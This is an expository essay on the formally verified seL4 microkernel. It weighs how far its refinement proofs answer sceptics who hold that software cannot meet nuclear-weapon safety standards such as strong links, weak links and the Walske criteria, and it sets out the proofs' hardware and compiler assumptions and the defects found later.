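# Formally verified microkernels and whether small software can carry strong safety claims

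## What physical safety mechanisms promise and why software was held unable to match them

A formally verified microkernel is a very small operating system kernel backed by a mathematical proof about its code. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privilege over the hardware. It allocates memory and processor time and controls what each program can access. A microkernel keeps only the few functions that must have that privilege. File systems, device drivers and network code run outside it as ordinary programs, where a fault can do less damage.

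A proof about code needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the program has a stated property in every case the model allows. The proofs are long and mostly tedious, and a human reader would miss errors in them, so a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, checks every step. The developers of seL4, a microkernel of about ten thousand lines of code, used Isabelle/HOL to prove that the code follows its specification.

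Nuclear weapons offer a demanding comparison for judging how strong a safety claim such a proof can support. Their designers work to published numerical limits on accidental detonation. They base their safety case on switches, barriers and melting points, and have given software a narrow role in it.

### Always and never

Designers use "always/never" to mean that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and must never work otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories is the US laboratory responsible for integrating the whole weapon system, and so for its overall safety. Its staff still use the phrase, for instance in *Sandia’s unique role in nuclear deterrence*. The two demands conflict, because every device that blocks an accidental detonation can itself fail and turn an authorised launch into a dud. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra safety switch on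 missile warheads for that reason, as the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

In the first weapons, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosive until shortly before use, so a crash could not produce a nuclear detonation. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the material inside the weapon, and safety came to depend on electrical switches. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that engineers assumed, without a technical basis, that soldered joints would open in an accident or that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. A small motor running on 28 volts from the aircraft turned many of the "ready/safe" switches, and a shorted wire could supply the same voltage.

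On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. Parker Jones, another Sandia engineer, later reviewed the four safety mechanisms of the bomb that came down by parachute. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them, leaving only a low-voltage ready/safe switch. Donnell's slides list 25 switches of that type that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through malfunction or human error.

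Officials did try to put numbers on the danger, but the numbers did not compare. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened and others multiplied in the chance of the accident. A figure might apply to one weapon or to the whole stockpile, to a year or to a lifetime. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the body that set requirements for US nuclear weapon programmes, settled the terms in a letter of 14 March 1968, which Wolfgang (2012) quotes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. The Walske criteria limit the probability that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon has received its prearm signal:

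- In normal environments, the expected storage and operating conditions in which the weapon should stay fully reliable, the limit is one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, accident conditions such as fire, crushing or lightning, in which nobody expects the weapon to work but it must still be safe, the limit is one in a million per accident.

The accident figure is conditional on an accident having happened, so safer aircraft and more careful crews do not improve it. The weapon itself has to meet the figure in the aftermath of a crash.

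Sandia formed a safety group at about the same time, which concluded that existing methods could not show whether any weapon met such limits. There had been too few accidents for statistics, and the range of possible accidents was too wide. So its engineers burned and broke components to see what happened. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, circuit boards melted and formed new short circuits, and impact forced switches closed. The group kept the remains in a "burned board room" for visiting managers and defence officials. These were ordinary electrical parts, and the distrust of components that behave unpredictably in a fire began with them and later extended to computers.

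### Strong links, weak links and barriers

The design approach that came out of this work, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, starts from *isolation*, which means keeping energy away from the components that a detonation needs. Barriers provide most of this isolation by enclosing the detonators, firing circuits and explosive in a conducting shell that shuts out stray electrical energy. The shell needs an opening so that the weapon can still work when authorised, and a strong link guards that opening. A strong link is a mechanical switch that blocks arming energy until it receives one specific signal pattern, and its designers build it to stay safe when damaged. An accident is very unlikely to produce this pattern, known as the unique signal, and a wrong step in it locks the switch. The principle of *incompatibility* is to choose energy or information that nothing else will duplicate by chance.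 The 28-volt motor switch violated this principle because half the wires in a bomber could have operated it.

No barrier survives every fire, so the principle of *inoperability* relies on a weak link, a component needed for detonation that is designed to fail permanently before the strong link or barrier does. In an example from Donnell's slides, a capacitor serving as the weak link fails at 300°F and the strong link holds until 1100°F, so detonation is already impossible when the strong link fails. Wolfgang compares the pair to an ice cream bar and a steel padlock in the same fire. The fourth principle, *independence*, requires that the failure of one safety subsystem not cause another to fail. Designers usually provide three subsystems, two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. Independence lets them combine a modest figure for each into the figure Walske demanded for the whole.

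Donnell bases the case that physical safety mechanisms will work in unforeseen accidents on what he calls the first principles of physics and chemistry, meaning inherent characteristics of materials such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. A weak link made of the right material will fail near a known temperature whatever started the fire. Tests help engineers calibrate their simulations, but Donnell denies that testing alone can make a weapon safe, because tests to destruction are too expensive, the facilities are lacking, and no number of tests would cover all the possible accidents.

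The physical claim is itself an argument from premises to a conclusion about untested cases, which matters for the comparison with software. It assumes that the factory used the specified material and that the fire does not heat the strong link long before it heats the weak link. These are good assumptions, and engineers can check some of them.

The doctrine allows active devices as well as inert ones. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, ranks inherent safety first and passive safety second, but accepts active devices if the physics behind them is solid for the environments in question.

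### The case against software

The sceptical thesis is that software can never support a claim of this kind. It has four premises: (1) testing cannot cover all of a program's states; (2) nobody can derive software's behaviour from physical law; (3) nobody can predict its behaviour in an accident; and (4) nobody can justify a very small failure probability for it. Different people hold these premises, with different degrees of commitment, and some are better supported than others.

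Laura Epifanovskaya, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses who had earlier worked as an engineer in the nuclear weapons complex, states premise 1 most clearly in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (2022). She considers a program with four variables, each of which can hold any of 2³² values, giving 2¹²⁸ combinations. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 10²⁸ years. She also cites Toyota cars that kept accelerating after the driver released the pedal. In 2013 a jury, relying on expert testimony, traced the fault to an unforeseen state in the throttle-control software. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a 2016 Sandia poster by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, makes the general point that testing can show that a device functions but not that it never fails.

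Premise 1 is true of nearly all programs, though it can fail for a tiny one. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Department of the Air Force, 2020) permits one otherwise forbidden memory technique if the developer has tested the algorithm on every possible combination of addresses. Premise 1 also applies to hardware. Donnell says much the same about testing weapons in fires, and Wolfgang estimates that verifying a one-in-a-million probability by test would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would build for the weapons themselves.

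Premise 2 is supposed to set software apart. Nobody quoted here states it outright, but it follows from applying Donnell's demand for first principles to a program, which he does not do. An alloy's melting point does not depend on what its designer intended. A processor also obeys physics, but it obeys the same physics whether its program is correct or badly wrong, so physics alone cannot show that the program is correct.

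*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) is the Sandia report on the signal that opens a strong link. It observes that when the signal is sent as voltage pulses down a wire, basic physics guarantees that the pulses arrive one at a time and in order. A digital channel doesn't guarantee this, because it can store several pulses in one message, release them together or change their order. Engineers tend to want it to do so because that is more efficient.

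Premise 3 also comes from Mueller and colleagues. They describe the response of the equipment between the crew and the strong link, computers included, as "unknown and unknowable" in an accident. They warn against assuming that unknown means random, because cable layouts, circuit boards and programming algorithms all build in tendencies that may lead a damaged machine to produce regular patterns. Finding out what each piece would do in each accident would be prohibitively expensive, and every modification would require more of the same work.

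The report's remedy is to keep safety from depending on the answer, while allowing software to do other work in the weapon system. Computers may sit in the channel as format translators. A translator converts one step of the signal from one form into another and passes it on before accepting the next, and it holds no record of the whole pattern. At the point where the crew enters the signal, the report rules out relying on circuits or algorithms to detect and block an accidental entry, because the accident may disable them too.

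The Air Force allows software to do more. Its manual covers software that handles the commands to prearm, arm or release a weapon. Such software is usually certified, often with verification by an organisation independent of the developer. One suggested design is a small separate processor or logic device whose only task is to monitor a "keep alive" message from the main processor and deactivate all critical functions if the message stops. According to the manual, such a device could be very small and easily designed to meet the safety requirements. The manual governs Air Force systems, not the strong links inside warheads, and the Air Force was rewriting it in June 2025. Still, it is official acknowledgement that the size of a piece of software affects what one can claim for it.

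Epifanovskaya accepts premise 4, the one about numbers, for software that developers have checked in the standard way. She argues that testing cannot bring a digital weapon up to the Walske criteria. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) makes a broader judgement, rating present methods of digital assurance as insufficient for evaluating the risks that digital technology brings to high-consequence systems, which include more than weapons. Both judgements concern the evidence people usually have. They do not establish that no evidence could ever justify a very small number, and a proof is the obvious candidate for better evidence.

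### Epifanovskaya's answer

Epifanovskaya thinks software is coming to nuclear weapons regardless, so she wants formal methods to be mandatory for all of it, from the design stage on. Aircraft such as the B-21 communicate through digital interfaces, so their weapons must as well. Processors are also convenient because an engineer can fix a fault by changing a few lines of code, while a custom chip from a secure facility might take months.

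Her reasoning is based on always/never. Ordinary testing suits the "always" half, since one can run the program and see whether it does what it should. "Never" is a claim about every state the program could reach, so only a method that covers them all can establish it. One such method is model checking, in which a tool searches a mathematical model of the program for violations of stated safety conditions, ideally before anyone writes the code. She also expects mathematical descriptions to be simpler. Describing a thermostat's function takes several sentences in English but only one short equation, which is easier to check.

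Armstrong and colleagues were already working along these lines at Sandia, the laboratory that produced the unique-signal report. They start from a very simple abstract model of a weapon's digital controls and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the safety properties still hold. They note that these controls face stricter requirements than most commercial devices but are in many cases simpler, which makes them well suited to proof.

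In addition to proof, Epifanovskaya wants test weapons to be nearly identical to real ones, with the sensors built in permanently. She worries that someone could use the supply chain to insert malicious code that lies dormant whenever it detects a test, as the WannaCry virus did in 2017. A proof about the designers' code offers no protection if the weapon is running different code.

Her argument is a strong reply to premise 1 but is weaker on the rest. She does not explain what connects the mathematical model to the physical chip, which is where premise 2 applies, and she does not discuss a processor in a fire. She also does not show how a proof would establish a probability of one in a billion. She calls formal methods necessary for meeting the Walske criteria, which is easier to defend than calling them sufficient.

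### What would count as a counterexample

The sceptical thesis is about all software, so a single program that is an exception to one of its premises is enough to refute that premise. The program need not be typical, or one that anyone would put in a weapon.

A proof does not refute premise 1, because a proved program is no easier to test exhaustively than an unproved one. But the sceptic needs the broader claim that nobody can establish what a program does in every state, and a sound proof covering all the states would refute that. Answering premise 2 would require a program whose behaviour follows from rules that the processor really obeys, much as a weak link's behaviour follows from a melting point. Answering premise 3 would require knowing in advance what the machine running the program will do when damaged, or at least what it will never do. Premise 4 fails if somebody can defend a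 figure at Walske's level for one program, with an argument that withstands the scrutiny a strong link gets.

Premises 1 and 2 together largely establish premise 4, even in normal environments, because if nobody can fully test a program or derive its behaviour, there is little basis for arguing for a small number. Premise 3 alone is enough to rule out relying on software in accidents. A program like seL4 could therefore overturn the argument against software in normal environments without affecting the argument about abnormal environments, which include the accidents the strong link was invented to handle.

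## What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4's developers used refinement to cover the states that testing cannot reach. Refinement compares a detailed description of a system, in this case the program, with an abstract one, the specification. The program refines the specification if it has no behaviour that the specification forbids.

### How a refinement proof works

Each description is a state machine, which consists of a set of possible states, a starting state and rules for moving from one state to another. The people doing the proof choose a relation, R, that pairs each state of the detailed machine with abstract states that represent the same situation. Paired states must agree on everything a user can observe, since otherwise one could pair every state with every other and prove nothing. They then have to show two things:

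- R holds between the two starting states.
- Whenever R holds between a detailed state s and an abstract state σ, and the detailed machine can move from s to s′, the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′.

Because R holds at the start and every step preserves it, every run of the program, however long, has a matching run that the specification allows. The proof can be finite even though the number of possible runs is infinite, because it considers one arbitrary step from one arbitrary pair of states. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), which reported the original proof, uses this method under its usual name, forward simulation.

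### A two-key interlock

An example is an interlock that may arm only if two operators turn their keys within 5,000 milliseconds of each other. For simplicity, key A turns once, and key B turns after it.

The specification has a clock, T, which counts the milliseconds since power-on and has no maximum value. T₀ is the value of T when key A turned. When key B turns, the interlock arms if T − T₀ is at most 5,000 and stays safe otherwise.

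The program has only a 16-bit counter, which counts from 0 to 65,535 and wraps to 0 about every 65.5 seconds.

```c
uint16_t now;     /* hardware adds 1 every millisecond */
uint16_t start;   /* value of now when key A turned */

void key_A_turned(void) { start = now; }

void key_B_turned(void) {
    uint16_t gap = now - start;
    if (gap <= 5000) armed = 1;
}
```

The subtraction gives the remainder after dividing the true gap by 65,536, so it discards complete cycles of the counter. A programmer who had thought about wrapping could still reasonably believe that the code handles it, because the result is correct when the turns are close together, even if the counter wraps once between them. If key A turns at 65,000 ms and key B at 67,000 ms, the counter reads 1,464 at the second turn, and 1,464 minus 65,000 in 16-bit arithmetic is 2,000.

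| True gap (ms) | Gap in the code | Specification | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | arms | arms |
| 5,001 | 5,001 | stays safe | stays safe |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | stays safe | stays safe |
| 66,000 | 464 | stays safe | **arms** |
| 70,537 | 5,001 | stays safe | stays safe |

If testers tried every whole-millisecond gap between the keys from 0 to 60,000 ms, the interlock would pass all 60,001 tests. The fault first appears at gaps from 65,536 to 70,536 ms and recurs in every cycle of the counter. If someone turns key B at an arbitrary moment long after key A, the interlock has about a 7.6 per cent chance of arming.

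Trying every value of the program's variables would not help either. At a million a second, a computer could try all 2³² combinations of `now` and `start` in 72 minutes. But when `start` is 0 and `now` is 464, the program is in the same state whether 464 ms or 66,000 ms have passed, so a tester who looked only at the variables would see nothing wrong.

The engineers start the proof with a natural choice of R. It requires that `now` equals T modulo 65,536, that `start` equals T₀ modulo 65,536 once key A has turned, and that the program and the specification agree on whether the interlock has armed. The engineers then check each kind of step.

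1. *Power-on.* T and `now` are both 0 and the interlock is safe in both descriptions, so R holds.
2. *A millisecond passes.* T goes up by one, and so does `now`, wrapping if necessary. R still holds.
3. *Key A turns.* The specification copies T into T₀ and the code copies `now` into `start`. R still holds.
4. *Key B turns.* The code arms if its gap is at most 5,000. By R, that gap is (T − T₀) modulo 65,536. The engineers therefore have to prove that T − T₀ is at most 5,000 whenever (T − T₀) modulo 65,536 is. That is false, and 66,000 is a counterexample.

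The proof fails at step 4 because nothing in the hypotheses keeps T − T₀ below 65,536. An engineer can find the bug by asking what happens when the difference exceeds that limit. No other choice of R would complete the proof, because a completed simulation would imply that the code never arms after a long gap, and it does. For example, if R requires `now` to equal T exactly, the proof fails earlier, at step 2, when T reaches 65,536 and `now` returns to 0.

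Changing to a 32-bit counter would move the fault to gaps of about 49.7 days. Tests would be even less likely to find it, and the proof would still fail at step 4. Adding a flag, `expired`, would fix the fault and allow the proof to succeed. On every millisecond tick after key A turns, the code computes the gap and sets the flag if the gap has reached 5,001. Key B arms the interlock only if the flag is clear.

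To prove the repaired version correct, the engineers need an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The invariant here is that if key A has turned and the flag is clear, then T − T₀ is at most 5,000. This is true when key A turns, because the difference is 0. The next tick can raise the difference to at most 5,001, which is still far too small for the code to miscalculate it from the counter, so the code sets the flag in time. The flag then stays set, which remains correct because the true gap can only grow. The flag is therefore correct at step 4, however long the operators wait.

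The engineers also have to check that no other part of the program clears the flag by mistake, which is easy here because there is hardly any other code. The proof also depends on the specification tracking actual elapsed time. If its writers had copied the 16-bit counter into it, the original program would have passed all four steps and still armed after 66 seconds.

### From the specification to the C code

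The seL4 proof has the same structure with another layer in the middle.

The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does without describing how. If several results would be acceptable, it allows all of them. For example, the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. The *executable specification* adds the algorithms and data structures. Here the scheduler must search a set of queues in order of priority. The team first wrote this layer as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, so that they could run it on a simulated machine. A tool then translated it into Isabelle/HOL. The programmers later rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.

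Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable specification. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, which means that every behaviour of the program is one the specification allows. This property is called functional correctness. Isabelle users write "sorry" in place of any part of a proof they have not yet completed. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

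The state machines in the proof include the programs that run on top of the kernel. The model allows these programs to make any change to any memory they can reach between kernel calls. The theorem therefore covers hostile and faulty programs as well as correct ones, and every sequence of requests they could make. In such a proof, Epifanovskaya's four variables would be unknowns in a formula, and the number of values they could take would hardly matter.

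As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or follow a null pointer, and no program can subvert it with malformed arguments or a buffer overflow. No amount of testing could guarantee this. People have therefore established what at least this program does in every state the model allows, and the sceptic's argument depends on that being impossible.

The 2009 proof does not cover about 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. It applies only to code written in a restricted form of C, without `goto` statements, calls through function pointers or the usual way of passing the address of a local variable. It also does not establish how long operations take or whether the specification is a good one.

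### Invariants in a real kernel

The interlock needed one invariant, while Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 for seL4. About 80 per cent of the effort on the upper half of the proof went into establishing them. Many are simple. For example, kernel objects do not overlap in memory, and every link in a two-way list has a matching link back. Proving them is difficult because a kernel's parts share data. A stray write in unrelated code can break an invariant about the scheduler's queues, so the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves each invariant.

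The most complex invariants justify shortcuts in the code, and the paper's main example is deleting an object. Programs on seL4 refer to kernel objects through *capabilities*, which are tokens that the kernel stores for them and that carry specific access rights. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that nothing still refers to the old contents. It keeps a tree recording which capability came from which, and checks only whether the block's capability has any children, which is faster than searching all of memory.

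seL4 can safely reuse a block of memory if the block's capability has no children, but proving this requires several invariants. Every object in use has a capability somewhere, and any capability for an object inside the block must be a descendant of the block's capability. If the block's capability has no children, then no object inside the block is in use. Under another invariant, if one object refers to another, the second provides a way to find the first, which rules out forgotten references from elsewhere. The kernel can therefore establish with one pointer comparison that nothing in memory still refers to an object in the block. Repeated tests of the deletion code could still miss an unusual sequence of requests that breaks this argument.

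### The defects that the proof exposed

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and other developers had started to adapt it for x86 processors. This work exposed 16 defects in the implementation. The proof exposed another 144, and the team made 54 further changes to the code only to make the proof easier.

Most of these 144 defects had simple causes. Programmers had made typing errors, misread the executable specification, or failed to update every place that a change affected. In one case the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. None was a flaw in the underlying algorithm, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

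The team had found the algorithmic mistakes earlier, in the proof that connects the two specifications. That stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of which related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Typical bugs were missing checks on input from user programs and operations that broke an invariant partway through. Typing errors made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs in the executable specification, even though the team had tested it fairly well. Klein and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing may miss many simple faults as well as subtle ones.

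The ratio of 144 to 16 understates what testing can do, because the testing came from student projects and an unfinished port rather than a serious test campaign. A better-funded test team would surely have found more than 16 defects. The proof gave the team a reason to think that no defects of this kind were left, which they would not have had even if testing had found all 160.

### Security, machine code and timing

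A functionally correct kernel follows its specification but may still be insecure. The seL4 team therefore proved further properties of the specification, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes under three headings. *Integrity* means a program cannot modify data without authorisation. *Availability* means it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. *Confidentiality* means it cannot learn information from other programs without authorisation.

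Integrity holds only if the system's designers have not given the programs write access to each other's data, since the kernel enforces whatever permissions it receives. The team built a program that sets up the permissions at start-up from a written description, and proved that the result matches it. This proof covers one 32-bit Arm configuration.

The availability result depends on an unusual way of managing memory. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, explains in the overview *seL4* that the kernel allocates no memory of its own after it has started. A program that asks the kernel to create something must supply the memory from its own share, so it cannot exhaust another program's. This argument does not cover processor time. In the standard version, a high-priority program can still keep others from using the processor. A separate version for *mixed-criticality systems*, in which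 safety-critical programs share a processor with less important ones, lets designers cap each program's time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, leaving 80 per cent of the processor for everything else.

Confidentiality requires a different kind of proof. microkerneldude's blog post *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) points out that blocking unauthorised reading is not enough to stop secrets from leaking. One program may signal to another through a change in the kernel's own data. To rule this out, the proof must show that an observer cannot distinguish between two runs that differ only in the secret.

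Ordinary refinement does not preserve that property. The abstract scheduler may pick any program that is ready, so an implementation that picked according to a secret bit would satisfy the specification and leak the bit. The proof has to rule out such choices separately. The theorem applies only between *domains*, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a fixed timetable. The model also omits timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long its own operations take. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, acknowledges this omission and that the conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

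These proofs cover the C code, but a processor runs machine code. The team used the GCC compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and almost certainly contains bugs. GCC may also interpret an ambiguous part of the C language differently from the proof. The team addresses both risks with *translation validation*, which checks each compiled kernel rather than proving that the compiler is always right. A separate set of tools uses a mathematical description of the processor's instructions to prove that the machine code matches the C code as interpreted in the functional correctness proof. If the compiler has made a mistake, this proof fails.

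Translation validation extends the refinement chain to a fourth layer, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The method covers the verified C code but not the handwritten assembly or the start-up code. According to Trustworthy Systems, it works only at moderate optimisation levels.

Functional correctness guarantees that every kernel call ends, but it sets no limit on how long a call can take. Heiser reports a separate analysis of worst-case execution time that does set a limit. That analysis was done for Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete. It requires the number of clock cycles each instruction can take, and it went out of date when Arm stopped publishing those figures.

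Heiser wrote in March 2026 that his group had re-established the timing analysis for open-source RISC-V processors. However, the entry for his September talk in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) still lists two parts as current work: re-establishing the analysis for the 64-bit mixed-criticality kernel and finding sound bounds on instruction times. Until both are finished, an engineer who needs a guaranteed response time from the current kernel should not rely on the old result.

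### Which versions have which proofs

Each proof applies to one configuration of the kernel, meaning a particular processor type with certain options switched on. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. A dash means the Foundation has announced no completed proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
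|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes, 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes, 2026 | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | in progress | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | – |
| Any multicore version | in progress | – | – | – |

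The 64-bit Arm proofs include hypervisor mode, which lets the kernel host whole operating systems as guests. The x86 proof omits both this mode and the fast path, an optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages. The list of configurations has no separate entry for availability. It also omits the machine-code proof for RISC-V, which Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* as the first for any 64-bit processor.

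Two entries have changed since Heiser's overview of March 2026. He described the mixed-criticality version as unverified and expected its proof in 2027, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, reports a functional correctness proof for this version on 64-bit RISC-V and ongoing work on one for 64-bit Arm. According to the release notes, work on these proofs also uncovered a number of the problems fixed in the release, so verification was still uncovering defects in new kernel code 17 years after the original result. Heiser also listed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm as unfinished. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, has since completed it.

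People run multicore versions of seL4, but none of the proofs covers them, because every theorem above assumes that the kernel runs on one core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) puts an asterisk after the phrase "most highly assured operating system kernel" to note that it applies only when seL4 runs on a single core.

Concurrency makes a multicore kernel harder to verify. In the usual design, all cores share the kernel's data, so one core may read or change data while another is partway through an operation and has temporarily broken an invariant. *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels* (McLeod, 2022) presents an alternative called a multikernel. Each core runs its own copy of the kernel with its own data, and user programs handle communication between cores. No concurrency arises inside any one copy, so the proof is much more like the existing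 one.

The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proof to be finished in the third quarter of 2028. At the September 2026 summit, engineers from Riverside Research, a US non-profit, presented a prototype of a different design, in which one kernel on one core serves programs on all the others. They had only a preliminary idea of how to prove anything about it.

### Who checks the proof

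One objection to all such work is that people should not trust proofs of programs. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made it in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, looked for simpler versions and used the result in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. They thought a proof that a program is correct was too long, shallow and dull for anyone to want to read, let alone teach or build on, so it would never earn the kind of trust that a good theorem has.

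The original seL4 proof is about 200,000 lines long, so it would be unreasonable to ask anyone to check it by eye. Isabelle checks it by applying the same rules to every line, which answers the worry that an unread proof may contain a false step.

Isabelle might contain a mistake, but Klein and colleagues give two reasons for confidence. They built up the mathematics and the meaning of C from basic definitions instead of adding axioms that might have been false. Isabelle can also export a proof for a small, separate program to check. Isabelle's wide use answers the objection better. People use it for many unrelated proofs, so it gets the repeated use and scrutiny that De Millo and his colleagues thought a program proof would never get.

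The record since 2009 gives this reply some support. The seL4 Foundation states in its account of the proofs that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, people have found defects in the parts the proofs do not cover. The claim comes from the kernel's own maintainers, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so outsiders have had the chance to contradict it.

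The objection still applies to the parts of the argument that a machine cannot check. Isabelle can confirm that the C code refines the specification, but people have to decide whether the specification describes a kernel they want and whether the models of C and of the processor match the real ones. These texts are much shorter than the proof. The abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, about a third of the 15,000 lines that the C code takes up in the same notation. A determined engineer can read that much, and developers who build systems on seL4 have a practical reason to do so. The maintainers also test verified code to find out whether it behaves as its designers intended, which a proof cannot establish.

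## What the proof assumes about working hardware

seL4's chain of refinement proofs ends at a hardware model, the mathematical description of the processor and memory that the proof uses in place of the real machine. The chain answers premise 2, that nobody can derive software's behaviour from physical law, only if the real machine behaves as the model does. That is a substantial condition even for an undamaged processor running at its rated temperature, voltage and speed.

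The seL4 proofs depend on more assumptions than a weak link does, and some are much harder to check than a melting point, which anyone with a furnace can measure. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, and the maintainers regard the list as an advantage. They argue that someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few "small, specific, and easy to understand pieces" instead of thousands of lines of code.

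### The published list

The team assumes that the kernel's handwritten assembly is correct, which on Arm is about 340 lines, down from about 600 in 2009. This code saves a program's registers when the program enters the kernel, restores them when the kernel returns to the program, and operates the hardware directly. The main proof relies on a formal definition of C that does not cover assembly instructions, so people review these lines by hand. The assumption is false if the code saves the wrong register or omits one.

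The boot code puts the kernel into a consistent starting state. The proof leaves this code out, so the team assumes that the relation R holds at the start. If the boot code left two kernel objects overlapping in memory, R would not hold, and the proof that later steps preserve it would guarantee nothing useful. The code also relies on memory information from the board's firmware and description files, which may be wrong. The boot code could in principle be verified, since the team once proved an earlier version correct against an executable specification.

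The proof leaves out caches, which hold fast copies of recently used memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent address translations. It assumes that the kernel manages both correctly and that managing them does not affect the kernel's behavior. This greatly simplifies the proof, because each address then holds one value instead of several copies that may disagree.

The copies in cache and RAM do sometimes disagree. seL4 clears memory before reusing it, but on some Arm chips the zeros reached only a shared level of cache, not RAM. A program that mapped the same memory as uncached could still read the old contents. In the forum thread *Sel4test CACHEFLUSH0004 failure*, a user describes a test that failed on one board although it had passed on every board in the project's automatic testing. Making the kernel flush the zeros all the way to RAM fixed it. *seL4 Version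 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists what appears to be the same fault, present since version 4.0.0. The maintainers thought it hard to exploit because systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries. It did break functional correctness, as they conceded, even though the theorem was still true of the model.

Address translation, or virtual memory, is partly proved and partly assumed. The team has proved that the kernel uses it correctly to keep programs apart. But the kernel's own reads and writes also go through translation, and the proof assumes that memory behaves in the ordinary way while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the team used Isabelle to check that the kernel meets certain conditions. The team itself judged that those conditions were sufficient, and the maintainers acknowledge that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

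The proof also assumes that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory. Many disk and network controllers also access it, through direct memory access (DMA), and a controller given a wrong address can overwrite the kernel. Gerwin Klein told the seL4 mailing list in December 2015 that the kernel does not prevent this and in general cannot, so whoever builds a system must check that the assumption holds. They can leave such devices out or verify the drivers. A better option is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that lets the kernel restrict which memory each device can reach. Even without DMA, a driver can halt the system on some processors by writing to a read-only device register.

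The last item, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass, applies only to the confidentiality proof. Timing is the known exception, but there have been others. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes one found after the team finished its information-flow proof in November 2012. The paper on the proof warned that the proof could miss a channel through a register that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor type the team had verified. Arm processors keep a small piece of state that records whether a program has reserved a memory location. The kernel did not clear this state when switching programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another. In response, the team searched a formal model of the whole instruction set for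 similar state.

Some assumptions hold only if the system's builder gives something up. The information-flow theorem required the builder to turn off the kernel's delivery of device interrupts, so drivers had to poll their devices for events. Murray and van Oorschot regard this as a severe restriction for many users.

The whole list depends on the general assumption that the chip works as the model predicts. Arm and RISC-V both have formal descriptions of their instruction sets, but Heiser points out that nobody guarantees that a given processor implements its description correctly.

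### The faults fixed in July 2026

Version 16.0.0 is a good test of the list because its developers focused on validating assumptions and adding checks to unverified code. The seL4 Foundation describes three security-relevant fixes, two of which affect verified configurations.

The first of these concerned cache operations on 32-bit Arm. A program on seL4 maps a *frame*, a block of physical memory, to an address through a page table, and the frame's capability records that mapping. If the program then unmaps the page table, the address stops working, but the capability keeps the old record. When the program requested a cache operation on that frame, the kernel did not check whether the frame was still mapped. The operation caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the whole system.

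The fault was present in every earlier version. It affected 32-bit Arm kernels that run without hypervisor mode, the configuration with all four kinds of proof. The Foundation rates it as critical. To trigger the fault, a program needs authority to map and unmap both frames and page tables. Two common frameworks for building seL4 systems, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components that authority. Any component that holds capabilities to unallocated memory could acquire this authority.

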